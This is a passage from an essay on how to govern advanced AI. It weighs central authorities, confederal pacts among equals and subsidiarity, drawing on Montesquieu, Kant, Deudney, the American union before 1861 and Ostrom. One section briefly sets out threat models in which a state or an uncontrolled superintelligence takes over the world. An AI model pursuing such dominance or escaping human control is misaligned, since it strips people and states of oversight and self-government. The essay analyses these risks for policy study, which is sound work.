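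Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement follows the distribution of power. They also argue that it carries less risk of tyranny than the present course, which might leave one to ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence. A small country might reasonably accept having no power to amend the agreement if the alternative were a superintelligence it could not resist. But that argument depends on the danger being real and fairly close. If it is not, the small country would have accepted intrusive inspections by two foreign governments and received little in return.

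### A centre with no voting rule

Both of those plans exist only on paper, but the United States has built a grouping with itself at the centre. Pax Silica, which dates from December 2025, aims to secure the chips, minerals, energy and other supplies that AI needs. In June 2026 its members included Japan, Germany, India, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. He reports that critics object that the grouping is non-binding, is too centred on the United States and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

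On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed that protecting the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure behind AI was a shared task, and resolved to set up working groups. The US State Department listed five. The declaration has no voting rule, no penalties and no procedure for settling disputes. It uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, which a footnote defines as artificial intelligence for some participants.

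The Turkish broadcaster A News reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did. When Helberg briefed reporters on 1 December, the South Korean broadcaster SBS still described a declaration by ten countries (*"Pax Silica" is for the freedom to decide the future*, 2026, in Korean).

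The United States does not need a majority of votes in Pax Silica, because its main powers lie outside the declaration. In the same month, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips through data centres abroad, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The department could do this under American law without asking the other signatories. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Helberg said that American-led systems should become "the global default" and complained that opponents were using dependency as "a leash". Countries that adopted American-led systems could become dependent in the same way.

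Defenders of the pact disagree. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, said in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* that countries achieve technological sovereignty through alliances, which he called "Collaborative Sovereignty". The declaration does promise to reduce excessive dependencies and build up participants' capabilities. Some participants also have things the United States needs, such as Japanese chipmaking equipment and South Korean memory chips, so they have some means of pushing back, though a member that only buys finished AI services has much less.

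Four days after the signing, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to ABP Live's *APEC Summit*. That position is incompatible with MIRI's agreement and with any global state that had authority over AI. It would also be hard to reconcile with Forethought's project, in which other countries could block major American decisions. Pax Silica does not conflict with Trump's position, because it gives nobody authority over the United States.

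On the same day, Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. According to JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue 'peace declaration' at historic summit*, their joint declaration dealt with nuclear risk, fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and the International Criminal Court, and set no timetable. An Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), said the meeting had unnerved smaller countries, which feared the three men wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence. A two-member council for AI would probably cause similar alarm.

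Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not divide along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive blocs, according to Sky News Arabia's *What is the "San Francisco Declaration"?* (2026, in Arabic). China has an interest in opposing the pact, which aims to reduce reliance on Chinese suppliers. The objection still has some force, because a centre that leaves out one of the two leading AI powers cannot stop that power from building whatever it likes.

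China also launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026. It had 29 members at launch, and the Standard's editorial puts the total at 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Kazakhstan belongs to both this organisation and Pax Silica. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

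## The case for a confederal pact among equals

A strong centre could punish a state that built a dangerous technology, but weaker states could do little to restrain the centre. Advocates of a confederal pact think states can get most of this protection without giving anyone that much power. The states would act together on a few matters, above all war, and each would keep enough strength to resist the others and the common body. The idea comes from eighteenth-century writers on republics, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney has since turned it into a general theory of security.

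### Montesquieu's confederate republic

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu wrote that small republics fell to foreign armies and large ones decayed from within. He thought citizens of a small republic could see fairly easily when an official put private gain before the common good. In a large one, some men became rich enough to ignore their fellow citizens, and some offices carried so much power that their holders wanted to keep it. A king could defend a large territory, but the people would have to give up republican government.

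In Book IX of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu proposed that several small republics agree to form a larger one while each continued to govern itself. Together they could raise an army as large as a great monarchy's, and most politics would stay small enough in scale for citizens to monitor. His modern examples were the Dutch provinces, the Swiss cantons and, with reservations, the German Empire.

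Such a union would also protect its members from one another. If an ambitious man took over one member state, Montesquieu argued, the others would be alarmed and would still have forces that he did not control. In a union of seven equal provinces with 10,000 soldiers each, a usurper who had seized three would have 30,000 men against 40,000. If the union collapsed, its members would still be sovereign states. A country that had come to rely on the armed forces of a global state, as Wood proposes, would be much worse off if that state failed.

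The calculation works only if the provinces are of similar size. Each of the seven Dutch provinces had one vote in the common assembly, but the province of Holland paid about 58% of the common budget. If its share of the soldiers had been as large, Holland could have beaten the other six together. Montesquieu knew that members would seldom be equal. The confederacy he most admired, the ancient Lycian league on the south coast of what is now Turkey, gave each of its 23 cities one, two or three votes according to its size and taxed them in the same proportion.

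Montesquieu added two conditions. No member should make an alliance without the others' consent, a rule the Dutch had and the Germans lacked. The members should also have the same kind of government, preferably a republican one, because he believed monarchies were inclined to war and expansion and republics to peace. On his account, Greece was lost when the king of Macedon gained a seat in the Amphictyonic council, an assembly of Greek peoples. He was too kind to republics, since Rome was one when it conquered most of the Mediterranean. And the king of Macedon was dangerous partly because he was much stronger than the other members, which would have been a problem under any form of government.

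### Kant's league and the use of force

Immanuel Kant wrote *Perpetual Peace* (1795) in the form of a treaty. One of its preliminary articles requires states to eventually abolish standing armies, because an army that is always ready for war frightens other countries into building larger ones. Kant made an exception for citizens who train voluntarily to defend their country.

Kant sets out three main articles. Every state should be a republic, so that the people who would have to fight and pay for a war must first agree to it. The law between states should rest on a federation of free states. Foreigners should have a right to visit without meeting hostility. Kant's "federation" is a league of sovereign states, or a loose confederation in modern terms.

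Kant thought that states without a common law wrong one another just by living side by side, as people do where there is no government. He thought people could leave that condition by setting up a state with power over them all, and that they had a right to force an unwilling neighbour to join. But he argued that states have no right to force another state under a wider constitution, because it already has a lawful one of its own. He also argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

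Scholars disagree about whether Kant's league could use force against a member. In one passage he wrote that members need not submit to public laws and coercion, as people in a state must. Shortly afterwards he wrote that, according to reason, states can escape lawlessness only by accepting such laws and forming a growing state of nations. He thought states did not want this, so he settled for a league as a "negative surrogate" and warned that war might break out again at any time.

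Jürgen Habermas, writing two hundred years after *Perpetual Peace*, objected that a league without legal power over its members cannot be as permanent as Kant wanted, because it has to rely on each government's moral commitment to stay. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), read Kant's voluntary league and his federation with coercive powers as stages. States would begin with the league, and the federation would remain an ideal they could reach only by consent. Her reading makes Kant more consistent, but it fits less easily with *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he described a congress that states could dissolve whenever they liked and contrasted it with the American union, whose constitution made it permanent.

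On either reading, nobody may force a state to join, and the league starts without any police. Kant hoped that republics would be reluctant to fight, that trade would make war expensive, and that a powerful and enlightened people would form a republic that other states could form a league around. Wood replies that the weak members of such a league depend on the good behaviour of the strong. This applies especially to the powerful republic, and Kant said little about what would restrain it.

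### Anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy

Deudney (2010), in *Bounding Power*, first published in 2007, tried to work out what those restraints could be. He starts from physical safety, whereas Pettit starts from freedom. In the opening chapter, he says that people's security depends on whether something restrains those who can use violence.

Under anarchy, nothing reliably restrains violent neighbours. A ruler can restrain them, but then people have no reliable protection from the ruler. Realist scholars, who see international politics mainly as a struggle between states for power and survival, concentrate on the first danger. Deudney objects that this leaves out despotism at home, which can be just as deadly. He cites John Locke's remark that a person is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under that of 100,000 separate men.

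Each danger can also lead to the other. In *The Federalist 8* (1787), Hamilton argued that if the American states split into rival countries, the weaker ones would build standing armies to make up for their smaller numbers, and their neighbours would copy them. Frequent danger would then strengthen the executive at the expense of the legislature, and people who felt unsafe would accept it. A despot, in turn, may provoke a revolt or die without a clear successor, leaving the country to armed factions.

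Deudney's alternative is negarchy, in which people can stop one another from acting but nobody has general command. He cites Senator John C. Calhoun's distinction between the positive power of acting and the negative power of preventing action. A hierarchy has plenty of positive power but too little negative power. Under anarchy, states check one another, but only by arming and forming alliances as each sees fit, and they may misjudge what is needed. The members of a negarchy agree on the checks in advance and accept them as binding.

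Deudney therefore disagrees with the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt, whose claim that "anarchy is what states make of it" he calls too permissive. In Deudney's view, the American founders designed their union carefully because they knew what anarchy usually does to states, whatever those states want.

Some restraints need no design. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, explains that for Deudney a restraint may be material, such as a mountain range or the absence of advanced weapons, or something that people have to construct. When technology weakens the material restraints, people have to construct more of the other kind. Deudney's argument about the growing reach of destruction follows from this:

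1. An unrestrained power threatens the people it can reach and do serious harm to.
2. That area depends on geography and on the available weapons and transport. An army on foot might cover 20 kilometres in a day, so a city 400 kilometres away had almost three weeks to prepare. A nuclear missile can reach another continent in about half an hour.
3. Within that area, anarchy is too dangerous to leave alone, and a hierarchy over the whole area is dangerous too.
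4. The people in it therefore need a system of mutual restraint, and they need a larger one each time destructive power reaches further.

On this argument, a city might once have been a large enough unit, and later a region or a continent, but nuclear weapons mean the unit must now be the whole planet. They also worsen the problem of hierarchy, because the decision to fire them has to be made so quickly that it may fall to one person, with no time for a legislature to consult or overrule that person.

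Deudney concludes that the world now needs a government that works by mutual restraint, with divided power and strong arms-control institutions. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, contrasts this with a "Weberian" school, which wants a world state with real authority over its members. The school is named after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. A nuclear-armed member could ignore Deudney's institutions, and a world state could turn on the people it governs. Neither side has a reassuring answer to these risks, though a world state that had gone wrong would probably be harder to undo.

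Inoguchi is unsure how Deudney's world government would come about. Nuclear states would have to give up weapons they regard as their best protection, and a strong state that forced them to do so would create the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid. Inoguchi compares this to how Elizabeth I brought England's great nobles under royal control by establishing absolute rule. He also notes that Deudney plays down the history of such ideas outside the West. The American states had an easier start than the nuclear powers, since they had just fought a war on the same side and none had a large army to give up.

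### The American union, 1787 to 1861

Deudney's main historical case is the United States between the Constitutional Convention of 1787 and the Civil War. He calls it the Philadelphian system, after the city where the convention met. In his view it was neither an ordinary state, because the union had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a system of independent states, because its members had too little autonomy.

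The United States stopped being a confederation when the Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, so its example gives only partial support to a pact between fully sovereign states. After that, it resembled a confederation mainly in its military arrangements, since most of the armed men belonged to the member states.

**Divided sovereignty.** The Constitution gave Congress power over war, coinage and foreign trade, and left most daily government to the states. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, the best-known theorists of sovereignty, had thought such a division impossible because someone must have final authority. The American answer was that the people held final authority and had lent some of their power to each level of government. Bellia and Clark (2020), in *The International Law Origins of American Federalism*, explain that the law of nations also provided a rule for finding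 the boundary between the levels: a state kept every sovereign right that it had not clearly and expressly surrendered in a binding document. A lawyer therefore had to look for what the states had given up, rather than for a clause granting them a right.

The states had a share in the central government too. Each state legislature chose two senators, regardless of the state's size, and James Madison wrote in *The Federalist 62* that this equal vote both recognised the states' remaining sovereignty and helped to preserve it. The equal vote did less to preserve that sovereignty than he expected. State legislatures claimed a right to instruct their senators and recall any who disobeyed, but they could not enforce this right, and party loyalty across state lines became more important.

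In *The Federalist 46*, Madison compared the forces each side could raise if the central government tried to rule by force. He assumed that a country could support a standing army of at most one-hundredth of its population, which would give the United States 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. The states could raise nearly half a million militiamen under locally chosen officers, outnumbering the army by more than fifteen to one. A federal law of 1792 required most free white men aged 18 to 44 to enrol in the militia and bring their own guns.

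The militias also let the states refuse to take part in a war. After Congress declared war on Britain in 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to put their militias under federal command. Their refusal checked the central government's power and made the war harder to fight.

The federal army was small, with only about 16,000 soldiers in 1860 in a country of 31 million people. Congress could not vote it money for more than two years at a time. The states also agreed not to keep regular troops or warships in peacetime without the consent of Congress. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington had to call up nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. They came, but he could not have taken that for granted, because eight years earlier the Massachusetts militia had refused to put down a rising of indebted farmers under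 Daniel Shays.

The founders were less willing to divide military command. Deudney recounts that the convention considered a dual executive, like Rome's two consuls, and rejected it because of Cannae, the battle in which Hannibal destroyed a Roman army led by both consuls. The delegates gave command to a single president and the power to declare war to Congress.

**Balance between sections.** The states soon formed larger groups, which Americans called sections. By 1819 the main division was between the North, where slavery was disappearing, and the South, whose economy depended on it. The North had more people and so more seats in the House of Representatives. But the two sides had equal numbers of states, and therefore of senators, so the South could block any law in the Senate. Congress kept the numbers equal for thirty years, usually by admitting new states in pairs.

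| Years | States admitted | Free states afterwards | Slave states afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1819 | Alabama | 11 | 11 |
| 1820–21 | Maine, Missouri | 12 | 12 |
| 1836–37 | Arkansas, Michigan | 13 | 13 |
| 1845–48 | Florida, Texas, Iowa, Wisconsin | 15 | 15 |
| 1850 | California | 16 | 15 |
| 1858–59 | Minnesota, Oregon | 18 | 15 |

### Why it broke down

The balance between North and South depended on finding new slave states to match the new free ones. In Kansas in the 1850s, settlers killed one another over whether the territory would allow slavery. After California, Minnesota and Oregon joined as free states, Deudney notes, the Southern position looked irrecoverable unless the country expanded into the Caribbean. He cites the historian David Potter's observation that Northerners who believed in an American nation mostly opposed adding territory to it, while Southerners who denied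 the union was a nation wanted to extend it in every direction.

The division of sovereignty had also left open the hardest question, which was who was ultimately sovereign. Calhoun maintained that the people of each state still were, while nationalists such as Senator Daniel Webster thought a majority of the whole nation was. The Constitution did not mention secession, and no court had enough authority with both sides to settle the matter.

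In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without any electoral votes from slave states. Before he took office, seven states declared that they had left the union. The federal army was too small to stop them, so after Southern forces attacked Fort Sumter, Lincoln asked the states for 75,000 militiamen. Four more states then seceded, partly because they refused to help coerce the others. Both sides drew their first troops from the system of armed states that Madison had designed to resist a tyrannical centre.

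Defenders of Deudney's theory can point out that the union broke down when one of its restraints failed, much as the theory predicts. The union had also lasted 72 years under the Constitution, while the great powers of Europe went about forty years without fighting one another between Napoleon's defeat and the Crimean War. *The Long View*, a review of *Bounding Power*, infers that the early union differed from that European order only in degree. Deudney thinks the difference was fundamental, and he has a good argument, because American citizens lived under common laws and elected a common government, and no European balance of power provided either.

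The Civil War still counts against the design of the Philadelphian system. More than 600,000 soldiers died in the kind of conflict between states that the union was supposed to prevent. The balance could not adjust when one section grew faster than the other, and such uneven growth is not unusual. The North then restored the union by building a much stronger central government, so hierarchy settled the conflict after mutual restraint had failed. A better-designed pact might include rules for admitting members, leaving, and revising votes as the members' strength changes. But the American states tried to compromise even in the last months before the war, and a clause on secession probably would not have saved a union divided over slavery.

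The victims of the peace before 1861 included the nearly four million people who were enslaved in 1860. The South valued its votes in the Senate largely because they protected slavery, and Calhoun developed his theory of negative power for that purpose. When each member can stop the common body from acting, each can also protect its own rulers from outside interference, whatever they do to the people under them. Gädeke's distinction between a people and its government applies here, because the enslaved had no share in the sovereignty the Southern states were defending.

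The union also did not restrain its members' treatment of outsiders. Deudney acknowledges the many attacks on Native American peoples, some of whom governed themselves more democratically than the settlers did. He thinks these attacks cast doubt on the theory that democracies do not fight one another. He also accepts that circumstances helped the union. An ocean separated it from the strongest armies, most of its white citizens shared a language and British political habits, and settlers could take land in the west instead of from another state.

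### Superintelligence and mutual restraint

In 2024 Deudney and Devanshu Singh published "Bounding Superpowers", an essay on controlling superintelligence, in *Isonomia Quarterly*, a journal that calls for world government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the essay among works arguing that whoever reached superintelligence first might be able to take over the world, and quotes its comparison of a superintelligence's powers to those people have traditionally ascribed to gods.

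Rendall and colleagues describe the danger much as Deudney did in earlier work. They warn that a race between states could lead to war, and that a state which won a decisive advantage could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy. If humans lost control of the superintelligence, it might end up at the top of that hierarchy. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. Under Deudney's theory, the race and the monopoly would be two forms of the same problem, and the remedy would be for states to restrain one another before either went too far.

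The American devices may not work as well on AI. Madison could estimate how many soldiers each side would have, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. If states cannot tell how strong the others are, they will find it hard to know whether the restraints still hold.

Madison also relied on many weak forces adding up to a strong one. Half a million militiamen could probably beat 30,000 regulars, but intellectual ability does not always add up like this. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a close game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. If a leading state's AI were far enough ahead, the other members of a pact might be unable to match it however many weaker systems they combined.

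It is uncertain how far ahead one state could get. Some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues review expect a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, which might give one state a decisive lead before the others could react. Others think spies would soon steal the advance, or that countermeasures would protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. Mutual restraint is much more likely to work if the sceptics are right, because the other members would have time to notice a bid for dominance and respond.

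A union of armed states also spreads the dangerous technology among its members. This protects them from one another and from the centre, but it doesn't address Bostrom's fear that a single builder could ruin everyone. The American union dealt with a milder version of this problem by forbidding the states to keep regular armies in peacetime while letting them keep their militias. An AI pact could similarly forbid everyone, including its own common body, to build superintelligence, while letting members keep weaker systems and the means to inspect one another. This would require inspections that states are willing to accept. Even then, the ban might only delay superintelligence, because Rendall and colleagues and MIRI expect better algorithms to reduce the hardware needed to build it.

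Choosing the members is harder still. Montesquieu and Kant both wanted a union of republics, and Deudney's American example was such a union, at least for white men. A pact limited to republics would leave out China, which could then keep building whatever the members had given up. Including China would mean relying less on shared political principles and more on inspection and a common fear of losing control. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, and that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if broader agreements fail.

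## The case for deciding at the lowest workable level

A confederal pact protects states from one another and from a common centre, but its members still have to agree on which decisions to make together. Advocates of subsidiarity want them to consider each decision separately, starting with the smallest body that could handle it, which may be a school or a city rather than a state.

### A test in three steps

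The principle becomes easier to apply as a series of questions:

1. Can the lower level achieve the aim well enough by itself?
2. If not, would the higher level do better?
3. Is the improvement worth the loss of self-government?

A matter moves upward only if the answers are no, yes and yes.

European Union law contains versions of the questions about ability and improvement. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015), in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle*, point out that on a strict reading the treaty makes the Union's likelihood of success irrelevant. They suggest a more charitable reading that also requires a plausible estimate that the Union's action will work. Without one, governments might agree on a common standard lower than some of them already had, which could be worse than having no common standard.

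The treaty's subsidiarity clause contains nothing like the question about self-government. The legal scholar Gareth Davies, whom Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli quote, objected that the clause takes the Union's goals for granted and "simply asks who should be the one to do the implementing work". A country may have a good reason to keep a decision even if it would be slightly worse than the Union at achieving the goal.

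Follesdal lists six justifications for subsidiarity, including efficiency, freedom and non-domination. For AI, the main tension is between efficiency and self-determination. Under the efficiency argument, the people who benefit from a public service should control it and bear its costs. A town probably knows better than a distant ministry where it needs street lights. But the town has no veto, so its neighbours may overrule it if it benefits from a shared flood wall but refuses to help pay for it.

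According to the self-determination argument, people have an interest in controlling the institutions that shape their values and choices, partly because this protects them from domination. French speakers in Quebec can therefore claim certain powers even if the Canadian government could exercise them more cheaply. *The Limited Modesty of Subsidiarity* (Barber, 2005) treats national self-determination as a rival to the European principle of subsidiarity. A nation that claims a power simply because it is a nation need not show that it would use the power well.

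Subsidiarity gives self-determination only conditional protection. The principle permits centralisation once somebody makes a convincing case that it would be more efficient, according to a chapter on its philosophical foundations published by E-International Relations. Local control may also harm the people under it. South Africa's apartheid government created separate "homelands" for black people, and its defenders appealed to a Calvinist tradition of subsidiarity. Madison warned that a majority could organise oppression more easily in a small community than in a large one.

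Follesdal distinguishes between versions of subsidiarity that mainly protect local governments from interference and versions that promote the interests of individuals. He finds the person-centred versions easier to justify, but they give weaker support to local control, because they let a local government keep its powers only if this benefits the people it governs.

A higher level can also help a lower one without replacing it. The Confucian philosopher Mencius, writing in the fourth century BC, gave families the first responsibility for people who could not look after themselves. If a family failed, the community had to help, and after that the ruler, who was supposed to keep granaries as a last resort. Similarly, a national laboratory could test AI products for schools, and each school could use the results and still choose for itself.

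### What Ostrom found

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how polycentric governance works in practice. Many experts expected overlapping authorities to cause waste and confusion, so American reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge small police forces into large city departments. Ostrom and her colleagues compared Indianapolis suburbs that had their own small forces with similar neighbourhoods that the city police patrolled, and found that the suburbs generally got better service.

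A larger study of 80 metropolitan areas found little duplication between police forces. Small departments usually ran their own patrols, while larger agencies provided crime laboratories and training for many departments. The best size for an authority therefore depended on the task, and "policing" was too broad to assign to a single level.

Ostrom had earlier studied a groundwater basin under the suburbs of Los Angeles. Hundreds of cities, companies and other users pumped out so much fresh water that seawater began to seep in. Each user stood to gain by pumping more while the others held back. Some users went to court in 1945, and most eventually negotiated limits on pumping. A court-appointed official monitored the limits, and a new water district charged for pumping and used the money to refill the basin. The users solved the problem without putting one government in charge of the whole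 basin, though they needed a court, and this took more than a decade.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems around the world. She found that the arrangements that lasted tended to meet eight conditions:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- The users can take part in changing the rules.
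- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
- Users have a cheap way of settling disputes.
- Outside governments accept the users' right to organise.
- In large systems, small bodies operate inside larger ones.

These conditions are hard to meet for the most dangerous kinds of AI. A farmer can see whether a neighbour has opened a sluice gate at the wrong hour, but a government may not know what a foreign company is training. Small penalties for early violations help when a community can survive them, but they would be useless if the first violation was the release of a model that helped someone start a pandemic.

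Ostrom later applied her ideas to climate change, arguing that cities and regions need not wait for a global treaty because cutting emissions often brings them local benefits, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills. She also listed risks, including polluters moving to places with looser rules, inconsistent policies, poor certification and free-riding. A city that sets good rules for AI in its own clinics likewise benefits even if nobody copies it, but a country that stops training dangerous models may gain very little if another country carries on.

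### An early answer for AI

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of international institutions. They defined centralisation as putting the governance of an issue under a single umbrella body, and treated it as a matter of degree. They weighed six considerations.

| Consideration | What it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Fear of breaking the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) kept trade measures out of environmental treaties |
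| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements burden countries with separate meetings and reports |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months; from 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months |
| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
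| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | Rich states moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | Many separate trade treaties grew together into the WTO, but only over decades |

The tariff comparison slightly exaggerates the disadvantage of size, since the later talks achieved a deeper cut (38% rather than 26%). A single body's brittleness may be a greater danger than its slowness. It gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails publicly, it may discredit better proposals. But having several bodies can also favour the powerful, because only rich states and companies can afford to send experts to all of them.

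"Forum shopping" means choosing the institution most likely to give the desired result. It usually helps strong states, and most of the successful cases involved American leadership. But when talks on landmines stalled in one forum, campaigners and some sympathetic governments moved to another and obtained a ban.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for now and wanted somebody to monitor whether the various bodies contradicted one another, worked together, and filled gaps without being told to.

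This position was reasonable in early 2020, when few people outside research had used a large language model and waiting seemed likely to do little harm. Its weakness is that it sets no point for moving from monitoring to centralisation. Cihon and colleagues had already noticed that rules on computing power would affect almost every use of AI and that a few actors controlled most of the supply. Those facts make scattered institutions less likely to organise themselves, because the strongest actors can choose which institutions to work through.

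By 2023, AI had many more rules but still no central regulator. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) used a Council of Europe inventory that listed 166 initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 by national authorities. They described the result as partly overlapping arrangements with no clear hierarchy. They expected demand for global rules to persist because AI's effects cross borders and multinational companies develop it. The rival American and Chinese groupings of 2026 fit this description, but they look more like forum shopping by great powers than the cooperation Ostrom found between police forces.

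### A federal design with AI as an actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a federal design instead of choosing between one centre and many. It has four kinds of actor: people, the state, enterprises and AI itself. They count an AI system as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it, but they do not claim that it is conscious or has rights. Their examples include a British fraud-detection system that flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims, while the staff who might have corrected it relied on its outputs.

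Under this design, local communities could refuse to let an AI system operate in their area, much as some can reject a building project after an environmental review. Public, private and open-source developers would compete, people could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and any authority given to an AI system would expire unless renewed. The central layer would have fewer tasks but stronger powers. It would impose duties of loyalty on companies that deploy AI, run oversight bodies that can demand evidence, ban AI from decisions such as criminal sentencing, and provide public computing infrastructure.

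Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also want tasks to move between the layers. Rapid advances might justify temporary centralisation, and authority should return to the lower layers when central rules become too rigid. They suggest triggers such as measures of market concentration or the collapse of public trust, but they set no thresholds and do not settle who would declare that one had been reached. They admit that such a system could turn into "governance theater", with many committees and few decisions.

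Treating AI as a fourth actor helps explain why a benefits office may be unable to correct its own software. It is less helpful when the company that owns a system can change it or switch it off, because a check on the AI is then mostly a check on the company. A company might also use the idea to shift blame onto its product. The federal part of the proposal does not depend on this idea. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would have countries coordinate on catastrophic risks, basic rights and technical compatibility, and leave them free to differ on other matters. The subsidiarity test gives a way to decide which matters to leave to them.

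### Three decisions about AI

A school can decide whether its pupils may use a chatbot for homework, and can change the rule after a bad term. Most of the effects stay inside the school. A national rule would also leave more people living under a policy they opposed. Suppose two districts have 100 parents each, and 80 want a ban in the first but only 30 in the second. If all 200 vote together, the ban wins and 90 parents are outvoted. If each district votes separately, the first bans chatbots, the second allows them, and only 50 parents are outvoted.

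A school is much worse than a national body at finding out whether a chatbot stores children's conversations or encourages self-harm. The national body can test the product once for everyone and set minimum protections that every supplier must meet. Coursework that counts towards a national qualification also needs a common rule, because one school's lenient rule would devalue the marks of pupils elsewhere. So schools or districts still decide about ordinary homework, while product testing and examination rules move up to the national level, and none of these decisions needs an international authority.

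If a hospital uses a foreign company's model to read scans and the model misses a tumour, the hospital cannot judge who is liable, since it may be partly to blame. The lowest suitable level is probably the national courts, which can apply the country's own rules on negligence and insurance. Countries have good reasons to set different rules. A country with a public fund for injured patients may want fewer lawsuits than one where patients pay for further treatment themselves.

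A country with looser liability rules might attract medical AI companies, and its neighbours might call this a race to the bottom. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli discuss a similar dispute over provinces that cut taxes or protections for workers, in which the parties disagree about whether there is any harm to prevent. For medical models, countries can avoid most of the problem by applying the law of the place where the patient was treated. They can also require foreign suppliers to hold insurance or leave a deposit, so that money is available to pay any damages a court awards.

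One country alone would find it harder to detect a fault in the model than several countries sharing records. Suppose the model normally misses one dangerous tumour in every 10,000 scans, and a bad update doubles that rate. A country that does 20,000 scans a year would expect four misses instead of two. But even without the bad update, it would see four or more by chance in about one year in seven. Ten such countries sharing their records would expect 40 misses instead of 20, and chance would almost never produce that many. Countries therefore have a strong reason to pool incident reports, even if each keeps its own law on who pays.

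A state, the lower level in this case, cannot by itself prevent the release of a pathogen that an AI model helped build and that could start a pandemic. It can inspect the companies on its territory, license its biological laboratories and make sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers. Even if it does all this perfectly, a company elsewhere can train the model. If that company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people can copy them into any country and nobody can recall them. An infection would cross borders too.

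The state that hosts the company also has little incentive to stop it. Suppose the model is worth $10 billion to that state and adds $100 billion to the world's expected losses from pandemics. If the state bears 2% of those losses, it expects to lose $2 billion, so it comes out $8 billion ahead while the world as a whole loses $90 billion. The state may be able to prevent the training but unwilling to. A test based only on ability could miss this, as Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli note of the Canadian version.

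A higher level would do better only if it included the states able to train such models and could verify what they did. A treaty among careful states with no dangerous developers would formally satisfy the principle but change little. If the states able to train the models took part, they could agree on which models need testing, what results should stop a release, and who may inspect the developers. A common penalty could also change the host state's incentives, which is the general argument for central enforcement.

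The loss of self-government would be fairly small, because the rules would cover few developers. Leaving the decision to the host state would also reduce self-government elsewhere, since people in other countries would have no say over a deadly risk they face. Self-determination and efficiency therefore both support moving decisions above the state, but only those on testing, releasing and inspecting dangerous models. States can still license laboratories and prepare hospitals themselves, though shared standards for DNA sellers would help, since a buyer could otherwise order from the least careful country.

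### How almost any risk can move upward

The pathogen case moves to a higher level of decision-making because of how somebody described it, and critics can object that a determined centraliser could describe almost any risk from advanced AI in the same way. The centraliser could make a school's homework rule a global matter by describing the danger as "the manipulation of a generation by a few AI systems", or present a missed tumour as evidence that companies cannot control their most advanced models. Tallberg and colleagues argue for global rules partly because multinational companies develop AI, a reason that would apply to nearly every AI product on the market.

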